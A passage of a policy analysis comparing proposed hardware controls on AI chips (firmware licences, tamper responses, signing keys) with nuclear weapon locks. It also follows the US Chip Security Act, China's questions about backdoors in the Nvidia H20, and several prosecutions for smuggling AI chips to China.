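The second row has changed recently. Ansari wrote that sealed environments did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, but BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026) reports that a cloud company put such a system into production on 3 March, with encrypted links between the GPUs. The lack of multi-GPU support was an important obstacle, but the new system covers only one server, which is far smaller than a training cluster.

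A licence in firmware would be the quickest to introduce, since it might need no new chips. CNAS suggested starting with exports to places where smuggling was likely. But the licence would rely on security features that manufacturers built for ordinary commercial threats, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state. Cameras and other measures that reveal tampering might partly make up for this weakness if inspectors could visit.

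New hardware could be stronger but would take years to spread. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate security. Ansari cites a further four years for the chips to become widespread enough. If the firms had begun in December 2026, coverage would be broad sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI assistance might shorten the engineering, but owners would still have to replace their machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that a significant share of the world's computing capacity would remain outside any such system during the transition. The older chips would matter less each year as faster ones replaced them, but a government worried about the next few years could not rely on licences built into future hardware.

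### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already restricted the use of chips it sold to the public. In February 2021 gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards because people were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect this kind of mining and run it at about half speed. It also launched a separate line of cards for miners.

In March 2021 Nvidia confirmed that it had accidentally released software that removed the mining limit from the RTX 3060. It extended a revised limiter to more cards in May. By that summer outside developers had restored part of the lost mining speed, and in May 2022 one mining company announced software that restored all of it on most restricted cards. The limiter lost its main purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that needed no mining.

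The limiter lasted about fifteen months. It was a commercial measure on consumer cards, with much weaker protection than anything CNAS or Petrie proposes, so its failure doesn't show that a hardened licence would fail. But it did face motivated attackers, since thousands of owners could make money by getting round it and only one of them had to succeed and share the result. The first breach came from the manufacturer. A chip licence would also depend on the manufacturer's software releases, and a single mistaken update could affect every chip that accepted it.

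### Heim's caution and the replies

Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, co-led the February 2024 report that cited PALs as a precedent for a shared start switch. He sees computing power as a promising point of control but has been cautious about what chips can enforce. As Ansari notes, Heim and his co-authors called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven" in that report. In another 2024 paper, Heim and his colleagues judged that cloud providers could not yet verify customers' work in detail without seeing their code or data, though they thought the technology was getting closer.

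Supporters of the mechanisms mostly accept that today's hardware is too weak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges" and notes that most high-performance chips do not appear to have been tested by leading outside security experts. Repairing a flaw in the silicon could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. CNAS proposed relying on the controls in friendly settings first, and in hostile ones only after much more testing. It also proposed prizes for finding flaws in the security features already on sale. This would give the chip industry something like Sandia's adversary teams, except that anyone could take part.

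Ansari replies that chips don't have to be tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors don't need unbreakable seals, because a broken seal is evidence that something is wrong. In the same way, a chip that reliably shows signs of tampering could support an agreement between governments. This is a good answer where inspectors can visit and violations have consequences, but it doesn't help with a smuggled chip in an unknown building, because nobody will inspect it.

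Petrie responds with a different design, which would scatter thousands of small licence circuits through each chip, each controlling an essential part of its work. A circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Computer defenders usually have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that his design reverses this, because an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip.

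Petrie's argument is strong when an attacker has to defeat the circuits one at a time, but weaker when the design contains an error, because all 10,000 copies would share it. He recognises this and recommends mixing several designs that rest on different assumptions, including one that uses no cryptography. That would help, but each extra design also gives the manufacturer more to test and adds another way for a faulty circuit to stop an honest customer's chip.

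### Tamper responses, codes and connections

Nuclear weapon designers arrived at a tamper response that damages the weapon so that it can't detonate. In the flexHEG design, a disturbed enclosure would wipe the chip's secret keys, after which the chip could no longer sign a convincing report. It could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. This mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, which partly addresses the fear Pakistani officers had that American locks would contain a hidden kill switch. A false alarm would still destroy a working chip, and a large data centre has tens of thousands of chips. An owner of 100,000 chips would lose about ten a year if one enclosure in 10,000 went off by mistake annually, which is tolerable, but 1,000 a year if one in 100 did.

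A successful defence also means something different for chips. A thief needs only one working bomb, while Petrie's main aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A 20-hour delay would be dangerously short for a bomb, but if a skilled person needed 20 hours to defeat the protection on each chip, 10,000 chips would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of full-time work. A chip lock can therefore be useful even if experts can open it, provided they have to start again with every chip.

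Chip codes are far longer than weapon codes. The longest published PAL code has a trillion possible values, while Petrie's random numbers have 128 binary digits, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Machines exchange them, so no crew has to receive one over a poor radio link and enter it under pressure. If a million chips had a thousand circuits each, and each circuit's licence were renewed twice a day for five years, they would use about 3.7 trillion licences. The chance that the next random number matched any earlier one would then be about 1 in 10²⁶, far too small for anyone to open the lock by guessing. (Petrie's own total for licences is ten times higher, apparently through an arithmetical slip, but the conclusion is the same.)

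The chip also holds no secret code for a thief to extract, because its public key can only check licences, not create them. The issuer creates them with a private key. Petrie notes that anyone who stole the private key could produce unlimited licences and bypass the system. Destroying every copy of it would permanently disable the chips, because the matching public key is hardwired into them. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Backups protect against loss but give a thief more places to try. Officers faced the same difficulty in deciding how many headquarters should hold a weapon's code.

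Because a licensed chip, unlike a PAL, needs regular renewals, the issuer must choose how long each licence lasts. If a licence lasts seven days and the owner renews it daily, the issuer's service can fail for almost six days before any chip stops. But a smuggler can also use a chip for up to a week after the issuer refuses to renew its licence. With a three-month licence, lost connections would almost never stop a data centre's chips, but a smuggler could finish a substantial training run.

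Petrie's design has a further weakness on the "always" side. The usage allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power. After a power cut, every chip in the building would need a new licence before it could work, and whatever cut the power might have cut communications too. Petrie suggests satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as emergency measures. A hospital or military command that depended on those chips would want to rehearse these measures.

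### The issuer's power

A president who withholds an unlock code is restraining American forces, or allies using American weapons, whereas a licence issuer would be restricting the use of other people's property, in peacetime and perhaps in another country. The issuer might refuse a licence because the owner had smuggled chips or ignored a safety rule, but it could also refuse because of an unrelated trade dispute, and the chip would react in the same way. The flexHEG paper acknowledges that whoever sets the rules could "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the devices. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown political, since many states would find such a concentration of power unacceptable.

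One remedy is to share the power to sign licences among several governments. Suppose there are five, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to sign in a crisis. If all five must sign, the chance that honest owners lose their licences is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If any three are enough, it falls to 0.9 per cent. Governments might also wrongly approve a forbidden project. If each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that the project gets its licence is about 41 per cent when one signature is enough, 0.9 per cent when three are needed and 1 in 100,000 when all five are. A majority rule therefore protects fairly well against both errors. But these figures hold only if governments decide independently, and three close allies might well refuse together.

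Another remedy limits the effect of refusing a licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a baseline ruleset, which it compares to a bill of rights. Under these rules, a chip without a licence could still work in a small cluster, or run programs that the authorities had approved irrevocably. An owner who only wanted to run popular, approved models might never need a licence. But nobody could reliably correct a loophole in the baseline later, and an approved model might turn out to be dangerous years afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a weaker arrangement in which licensing would let the other side see what was happening but give it no veto. This would remove most of the potential for abuse, but the other side could no longer use licensing to stop anyone from running their chips.

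These remedies work only if the licensing hardware does what its designers say. A government may fear that a foreign supplier has built in a way to secretly withhold or override permissions. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, so publishing a design might not reassure everyone. They suggest that rival blocs justify each design choice to one another in detail, or that each bloc supply its own security processor and the device lock if the two disagree. A second processor might raise the cost of the protection from 5 to 10 per cent, which they think owners could bear. A fault in either processor could also stop the chip.

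### AI as attacker and defender

Firmware that enforces a licence must reject every false permission and accept every genuine one, so a single programming error may be enough to defeat the licence. AI makes such errors easier to find, both for owners who want to escape a licence and for the engineers who maintain the firmware. The engineers benefit more if they can make every chip install the repair, as CNAS and flexHEG propose. They don't have this advantage when the error is in the silicon.

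AI also reduces the work needed to prove that certain errors are absent. In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, and a computer checks every step. In *flexHEG*, Davidad cites an American military research project from the 2010s as evidence that people can build software with no exploitable bugs. But verifying even a small operating-system kernel, seL4, which Aarne and Petrie mention as a model for flexHEG components, took 20 person-years. AI models can now do part of that work, and engineers don't have to trust the model that wrote a proof because the computer checks it.

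Firmware for a licence is a good candidate for formal proof because it can be small and its main task is easy to state. Aarne and Petrie write that enclosures and other physical defences are less amenable to formal proof, and that designing them is a less established science than cryptography. Engineers will still have to test those defences by attacking them, as Sandia's teams did with weapon locks in the 1960s. AI-written proofs are therefore likely to strengthen the firmware faster than the enclosure, and they can't prevent the theft of an issuer's signing key.

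## The dispute over requiring chip controls, set against the nuclear record

Congress has been debating a much milder control than the licences and tamper-proof enclosures that engineers have designed. The Chip Security Act is mainly about finding smuggled chips. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025 and leads it with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist. By early December 2026 the Act had broad support in both parties but was not yet law, and its sponsors had dropped several of its original requirements.

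### What the Act would require

As first drafted, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. The department then had to study stronger controls. One was checking what a chip was computing, possibly through attestation. Another was changing how an illegally acquired chip works, which could have led to something like an operating licence.

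The latest published text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June 2026 as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. It would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", but the term covers much more than hardware. The department could accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, a trusted company's declaration that all its chips are accounted for, ping-based location verification, or another method it found convincing. The amendment calls the declaration an attestation, though it comes from the company and is not signed by a chip. Some kind of check would therefore be compulsory, but technical location verification would not. A July 2025 draft among the House Rules Committee's papers already counted on-site audits, so this loosening began within about two months of the bill's introduction.

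| Subject | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | A reliable way to check for illegal diversion |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger controls | Due in one year; covers workload checks and altering smuggled chips | Due in two years; names only protection against tampering, plus anything else the department chooses |
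| If the department finds a stronger control appropriate | It must require it | It may require it |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | No reading of the text as an order to require them |
| Waiver | None | Available on grounds that include American competitiveness |

If the June text became law at the end of December 2026, the main rule would be due by the end of 2027, and any stronger controls might not arrive until the end of 2030.

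Some of the weakening came after a House committee had approved the bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's March version, which required checks "to the maximum extent practicable" and would have made exporters report any chip that failed one. In the June text, the requirement applies only as far as it is consistent with recommendations that the Commerce Department will make, so the department could narrow the requirement in advance. The duty to report also became optional, as the final rule "may include" it.

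Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, makes a good practical point about the audits. They must be periodic but need not be random, and a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare. She also objects that the department is allowed but not required to keep a register of where each chip is and who uses it, and a ping is of little use without one.

The clause about kill switches says that nothing in the text may be construed to direct the secretary of commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places.) A similar clause covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Neither clause forbids the secretary from choosing to require these things, and the department would keep its existing powers under export-control law. The wording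 therefore gives a foreign buyer who fears a kill switch some reassurance but no guarantee.

### Two attempts to attach it to a defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on 26 March 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Representative Bill Huizenga's office, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, which reproduces the official record of the bill's progress. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described a voice vote, but the recorded count is better evidence. Bloomberg also reported that the effort had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

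Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Legislators often use this method to pass smaller measures because few members want to vote against the whole bill, but it is not reliable. Huizenga had drafted a similar amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, for the previous year's bill, and it did not become law. Another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, got further that autumn. It would have made chip makers serve American customers first. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the Senate had voted 77–20 for a defence bill containing the measure. Negotiators left it out of the final law.

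The Chip Security Act's prospects looked better in July 2026. A news report republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, in *Tech* (2026), cited several unnamed sources who said that Senate leaders would include the act in their package of changes to the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The package was also to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say in chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment.

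Senate Democrats then voted against opening debate on the defence bill because they opposed the war in Iran and the bill's cost. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212, and that Republican leaders planned to attach a contentious voting law to it. These disputes had nothing to do with chips, but they held up the chip measure, which no committee member had voted against.

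In November the three chip measures were still candidates for inclusion. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) quoted lawmakers and advocates who thought the measures had become more likely to pass after news that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. House members questioned Huang for twelve hours at the start of December, and a senior Republican said afterwards that Huang had "recanted" his position on smuggling into China (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*). On 3 December Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, whose Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

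Two days later the Act was still not law. If the present Congress ends in early January 2027 without passing it, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The arguments for and against

The sponsors mainly argue that American companies will export AI chips anyway, so the government needs to know where the chips end up. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that exporting them required "confidence that they don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". He added that AI chips affect decisions about the use of nuclear weapons, but cited no example. The June text would require the Pentagon to report each year on how China's Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based nuclear missiles, uses AI. Before the committee's vote, FDD Action, a lobbying group that takes a hard line on China, argued in its *Action Alert* (2026) that the Act would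 make existing export controls more effective.

This argument can appeal both to people who want more exports, because a check would make those sales safer, and to people who want fewer, because it would catch smugglers. That probably explains the unanimous vote better than any agreement about China policy does.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, wanted Congress to pass the defence bill without provisions that might hurt the chip industry (Tiahrt 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

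Foster gave a different account of the industry's view in an interview with *MIT Technology Review* on 12 November 2026, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said Nvidia's representatives had worked with him on the technical questions and that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

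Foster sponsors the bill and is describing a private conversation, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But Nvidia's monitoring software already uses signal delays, so it is hard to argue that the company could not build a location check. The association could still be partly right, because it also represents companies with less experience of such software, and a check that works for cooperative customers may fail against a smuggler. In March it was fair to call the checks "untested", at least against people trying to cheat.

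Feasibility also matters legally, because both versions of the bill limit the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. A company that persuaded the Commerce Department that pings were not yet feasible could expect a rule based on audits and declarations instead. This gave Nvidia a reason to be more confident in private than its trade association was in public, though Foster's story doesn't show that this explains the difference.

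Nvidia's public position has softened. In its announcement of 30 November, the company said it trusted Congress to limit which chips could go to countries of concern and in what quantities. It also supported legislation to give the new rules on remote access a firmer legal basis. It was vaguer on smuggling, promising to work with Congress and the administration. Nvidia was under great political pressure at the time, and its position may harden again if that pressure eases.

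### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia had earlier faced the opposite suspicion. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful AI chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Washington had agreed two weeks earlier to let sales of the H20 resume. The regulator noted that American legislators wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. It said American experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

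Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that anyone who discovers a deliberate weakness in a chip can exploit it, including criminals and hostile states. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that had built-in access for the government and in which researchers found serious flaws. He did not object to software that lets people find or wipe their own phones, because the owner controls it.

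Reber's argument is strong against a remote kill switch but weaker against location verification, which doesn't disable the chip. Location verification still needs extra firmware on the chip to answer the server, and any extra firmware can contain mistakes. The June text addresses this risk by requiring the Commerce Department to study whether stronger controls would introduce new vulnerabilities.

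The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. It may have been sincere, or it may have wanted a reason to steer Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because both motives lead to the same behaviour. Pakistani officials had suspected that American weapon locks contained a hidden switch, and chip buyers find it just as hard to rule one out by testing. The episode also shows that a bill can affect sales before it becomes law. Congress had not passed any tracking requirement in July 2025, but Chinese officials could already cite the proposal as a reason for distrust.

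Chinese distrust of tracked chips might help curb smuggling, because smugglers would find the chips harder to sell. The greater danger to American sales is that customers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, whom the US government wants to keep, will come to share that distrust.

### How permitted sales to China changed the debate

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200, a considerably stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. Much of Congress's attention then moved from smuggling to legal sales. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act that month. His committee approved it on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported.

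Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported the case for permitting sales, which was that the chips were not the most advanced and that buying them would keep Beijing dependent on American technology. It also reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had pushed back against Mast's bill. By July the Senate's version of that bill had softened too. It would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for 18 months instead of two years, according to the report republished by Banks's office.

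Permitted sales make a location check harder to interpret. When no advanced chip could legally be in China, finding one in Shanghai was evidence of a crime. Once some H200s are in China under licence, an official needs to know whether a particular chip was allowed to be there. A ping can identify the chip by its key, but the official can only confirm its licence by checking a register, which the June text makes optional.

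They also weaken the moral force of the sponsors' argument. A neocloud in Malaysia might reasonably ask why it should accept monitoring to keep chips out of China when the president has agreed to sell some there. Supporters can reply that the newest chips remain banned and that the government should choose the buyers. That reply is sound, but more complicated than the original argument that China must not have these chips.

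The Chip Security Act may even have benefited, because a bill against smuggling looks moderate next to one that would limit the president's power to approve sales. The act's sponsors present it as a way to carry out the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification.

### Why the weapon locks were adopted

The first weapon locks spread partly because the president could order them, the government paid for them, and the people who had to accept them sometimes got something in return.

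Kennedy's government owned the weapons and the laboratories that designed the locks, and the officers who objected were under his command. Congress voted extra money for the locks, so no unit had to give up another purchase to get them.

Even so, the order for weapon locks came in June 1962, about eighteen months after the congressional tour of European bases in late 1960. By December 2026, the Chip Security Act had gone almost nineteen months without a decision, which is not much longer. The larger delay with the locks came after the order, when installation took about twelve years longer than officials had estimated.

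The evidence that locks benefited their users in 1962 is weak, since commanders did not argue at the time that locks would let them disperse weapons more freely. The clearest case of such a benefit is the Minuteman launch code of 1977, which Strategic Air Command accepted because it saved manpower. A mandate from above had apparently not been enough to make the earlier lock effective.

Something similar could happen with chips if the control comes with a service that owners want. Nvidia's monitoring tool could be such a service, and the June text lists better "global inventory management" as a possible benefit of stronger controls. A company with 50,000 GPUs in six countries would want to know where they are for its own purposes. But this benefit is modest, and an owner can get it from software that reports to nobody else.

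### Whether easier exports could play the same part

Huizenga's first draft offered a larger reward, suggesting that chips with security mechanisms could allow "increased flexibility in export controls", with faster approval and bigger shipments for more countries. This is the nearest counterpart to the freedom to disperse weapons. In both cases a government lets valuable equipment go to more places because it expects to keep some control after delivery.

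The offer was never binding, because it appeared in a statement of Congress's opinion. The June text drops that statement and keeps only a requirement that the Commerce Department send Congress "any recommendations" for relaxing the export rules for chips that have the mechanisms. The department would have met that requirement even if it had no recommendations to send.

A firm offer could be worth millions of dollars to a buyer. Suppose a foreign cloud company orders 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, or $300 million in total, and expects them to lose all their value evenly over five years. Each month of waiting for a licence costs it about $5 million in lost value ($300 million divided by 60). If a location check shortened the wait by three months, the buyer would save about $15 million on this order, more than IAPS expected a whole network of landmark servers to cost in a year.

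Chip companies, however, fear losing foreign sales more than they fear running costs. An exporter with $100 billion in annual foreign sales would lose $1 billion a year if distrust of monitored chips reduced those sales by 1 per cent. The bargain would appeal to the industry only if easier approval added more sales than suspicion removed. Both numbers are unknown, and each side of the debate tends to discuss only one.

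Easier approval also works as a reward only for buyers whose chip imports the government restricts. The Commerce Department's rules of November 2026 require licences for five more countries, which increased the government's bargaining power. Every sale the government approves without asking for a location check reduces that power. The earlier export rule that tied approval for some data-centre operators to location checks had the right structure.

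Kennedy's officials sent the warheads before the locks. The Commerce Department could avoid that mistake by approving small shipments first, and larger ones after a buyer's chips had responded to their location checks for, say, a year. A buyer that wanted more chips would then have a continuing reason to cooperate, which NATO's commanders lacked once they had their weapons.

### Private sellers, foreign buyers and no single commander

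Private companies design and sell AI chips, and the government does not pay for the controls in them. The June text requires the Commerce Department to develop incentives for the industry but provides no money. Trump said the government would take 25 per cent of the revenue from H200 sales to China, so a control that discouraged Chinese buyers would reduce the Treasury's income as well as Nvidia's. Tighter control of nuclear weapons in 1962 cost the government money but did not threaten its income.

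NATO allies that wanted nuclear weapons had almost no choice of supplier, though they could try to build their own, as France did. A company that dislikes an American chip can buy one from another country or rent computing power from somebody else. The alternatives may be worse, but they give buyers a way to resist. Huizenga's amendment allows for this by having the Commerce Department assess foreign competitors every year. The secretary could waive any requirement after finding that it placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that it was inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign chips outside the rules. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The conditions are demanding, but the secretary would decide whether they had been met.

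No single official can order chip controls into use. Congress has to pass a law, and the Commerce Department has to write a rule after consulting three other departments and the public. Chip designers have to change their firmware, and owners abroad have to install the new version. Foreign governments may have data laws that restrict what a chip can report, and the amendment directs the department to be flexible about them. Kennedy also had to deal with allied governments, but not with thousands of owners.

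Controls are in one respect easier to introduce on chips than on nuclear weapons. Nvidia dominates the market, so its management can impose controls on a large part of the world's AI chips without any law. Its November requirement for neoclouds is an example. Software also spreads faster than hardware. The Army could not add locks to artillery shells by software download, whereas Nvidia's tool, introduced in 2025, covered 100,000 GPUs about a year later. But Nvidia could also drop any control it had adopted voluntarily, so the government would be relying on the company's continued willingness.

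### Three predictions about adoption

If chip controls follow the weapon locks, wide coverage will come years after the first official deadline. One testable prediction is that, two years after the Act becomes law, most advanced AI chips outside the United States will still not be subject to a compulsory check that an outsider can verify. The doubled deadline, the failures of 2025 and the small size of BIS, which would have to enforce the rule, all support this prediction. The main evidence against it is that firmware can be updated quickly, without the hardware problems that delayed the weapon locks. If Nvidia extended its requirement to all foreign customers, the prediction could soon prove wrong.

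The US Navy's long exemption suggests a second prediction, that the most trusted and powerful users will escape the strictest controls. The June text does not apply to chips inside the United States. For chips abroad, a company headquartered in the United States could comply by declaring that all its chips were accounted for. The department could also set different rules for different regions and companies. Nvidia's own requirement covers only neoclouds outside the United States.

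These exceptions have a reasonable case behind them. An export control concerns exports, and an American cloud company would have to show that it kept secure control of its chips through operation, repair and disposal. But the Navy said little about misuse by the crew when it made its case, and a company's declaration about its own stock has a similar gap. Kennedy applied his locks to both American and allied forces, whereas Congress has so far chosen to treat American and foreign owners of chips differently. That will make it harder to persuade foreign buyers that the checks are not aimed at them. This prediction would be wrong if the first rule required pings from American-owned data centres abroad.

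The third prediction is that lawmakers and officials will keep the mandate but weaken it until companies can comply by doing little more than they already do. The change from location verification to a list of acceptable methods fits this prediction, as does each change from "shall" to "may". Nvidia already visits customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there, so a rule that accepted periodic audits might change very little.

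However, the longer list has some strengths. Physical inspection was one of only two methods that met all the criteria in the Georgetown study. The June text also requires any method to allow "reliable verification", which a strict secretary could cite to reject a poor audit. Politics may also lead to stricter requirements. The November scandal made tougher legislation more likely, and the Commerce Department tightened its rules that month without waiting for Congress.

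The published drafts already show much of the evidence for exemptions and weakened mandates, so these two predictions partly describe what has happened. The final defence bill will be a better test. If negotiators restore a compulsory location check or the duty to report failures, they will reverse more than a year of concessions. If they include the June wording unchanged, the control's strength will depend on the rule the Commerce Department writes in 2027.

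## Circumvention by insiders and owners of weapons and chips

Chip companies and their customers will have to carry out any rule the Commerce Department writes, and some will have reasons not to. Use control on nuclear weapons also depended on the people who handled the weapons, and they repeatedly weakened it. Nothing published suggests that any of them had to break a lock to do so.

### How weapon controls failed with the locks intact

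The nuclear episodes fall into four kinds: a code that everyone knew, an exemption, late installation, and rules that people broke in daily practice.

According to Blair, every Minuteman crew knew that the code was eight zeros. The US Navy argued openly for an exemption for its missile submarines and won it. The practical result was much the same, because no code would have stopped a submarine crew if enough of them had agreed to launch without orders. Many weapons in Europe still had no locks in 1974 because they were installed late.

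The clearest case of daily rule-breaking is the Minuteman crews who slept on duty despite the two-man rule. Blair wrote that the Air Force also tolerated countless other "field procedures" that weakened nuclear security. As more recent evidence, he cited an official list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, or about 300 a year. They ranged from mechanical failures to security lapses and violations of the safety rules, some of them intentional. He did not say how many were intentional, so the total is weak evidence of deliberate circumvention. The list is also somewhat reassuring, because someone reported each incident, and five years without any reports would be more worrying.

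A wish to keep weapons ready explains the zeros and the submarine exemption, which together covered most of America's long-range missiles. It only partly explains the delay in Europe, where faulty batteries, expense and a shortage of new warheads also held up the work. The sleeping crews were simply tired. Nobody in these episodes wanted to use a weapon without authority, and the people who weakened the controls mostly wanted the government to be able to fire when it chose to.

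John Kane defeated an early coded switch, but he was a Sandia engineer looking for its weaknesses. If a hostile person ever defeated a lock in the field, the government would probably have kept it secret.

### Three American prosecutions

No law yet requires a lock on exported AI chips, so smugglers have had to deceive people rather than break a lock. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in their interview that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale creates an opportunity for smuggling. American prosecutors have brought cases against people at several of these stages.

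The largest case involves the server maker Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Steven Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the indictment alleges that they had a Southeast Asian company order servers that were really for customers in China. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.

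AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) values the technology that the three conspired to divert at $2.5 billion. The department's summary gives a value for completed diversions only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. If the charges are true, the total value of completed diversions could be anywhere from $510 million to about $2.5 billion.

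Prosecutors also allege that the group staged thousands of non-working replica servers for Supermicro's own compliance team. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real ones had already left for China. The indictment alleges that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer. In December 2025 the group allegedly used some of the same replicas to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection.

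Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy counts, covering export violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstruction of justice. His plea doesn't establish the guilt of the other two defendants, Liaw and Chang. EconoTimes reports that Sun's plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and that his sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that his trial had moved to March 2027, and EconoTimes more recently gave 3 May 2027 as his next court date. Chang is still at large.

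Supermicro is not a defendant, as its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) pointed out. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the company said it had disciplined staff in sales, technical support and business development, and dismissed some of them, for breaking its policies or code of conduct.

In the second case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* states that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company had received more than $50 million from China to help pay for the chips.

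In one order that The Wire China found in court documents, Hsu agreed to pay the computer maker Lenovo $55.6 million for equipment containing 2,400 chips, or about $23,000 a chip. At that price, $160 million would buy roughly 7,000 chips. The $510 million in the Supermicro case would buy about 22,000, though the real number is probably lower because complete servers contain other expensive parts.

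Prosecutors charged two other men in connection with Hsu's scheme. Benlin Yuan was the chief executive of a Chinese technology company's American subsidiary, and Fanyue Gong owned a technology company in New York. Workers for Gong allegedly relabelled Nvidia chips in American warehouses with the name of a nonexistent company. Neither man had stood trial when the department announced the charges in December 2025.

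The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a third, much smaller case, an indictment against four people that was unsealed in Florida in November 2025. They allegedly sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a supposed property company as the buyer. One of them, Brian Raymond, owned an Alabama electronics company that allegedly supplied chips to the others. Investigators stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 H200 chips. These were all still allegations when the department announced them.

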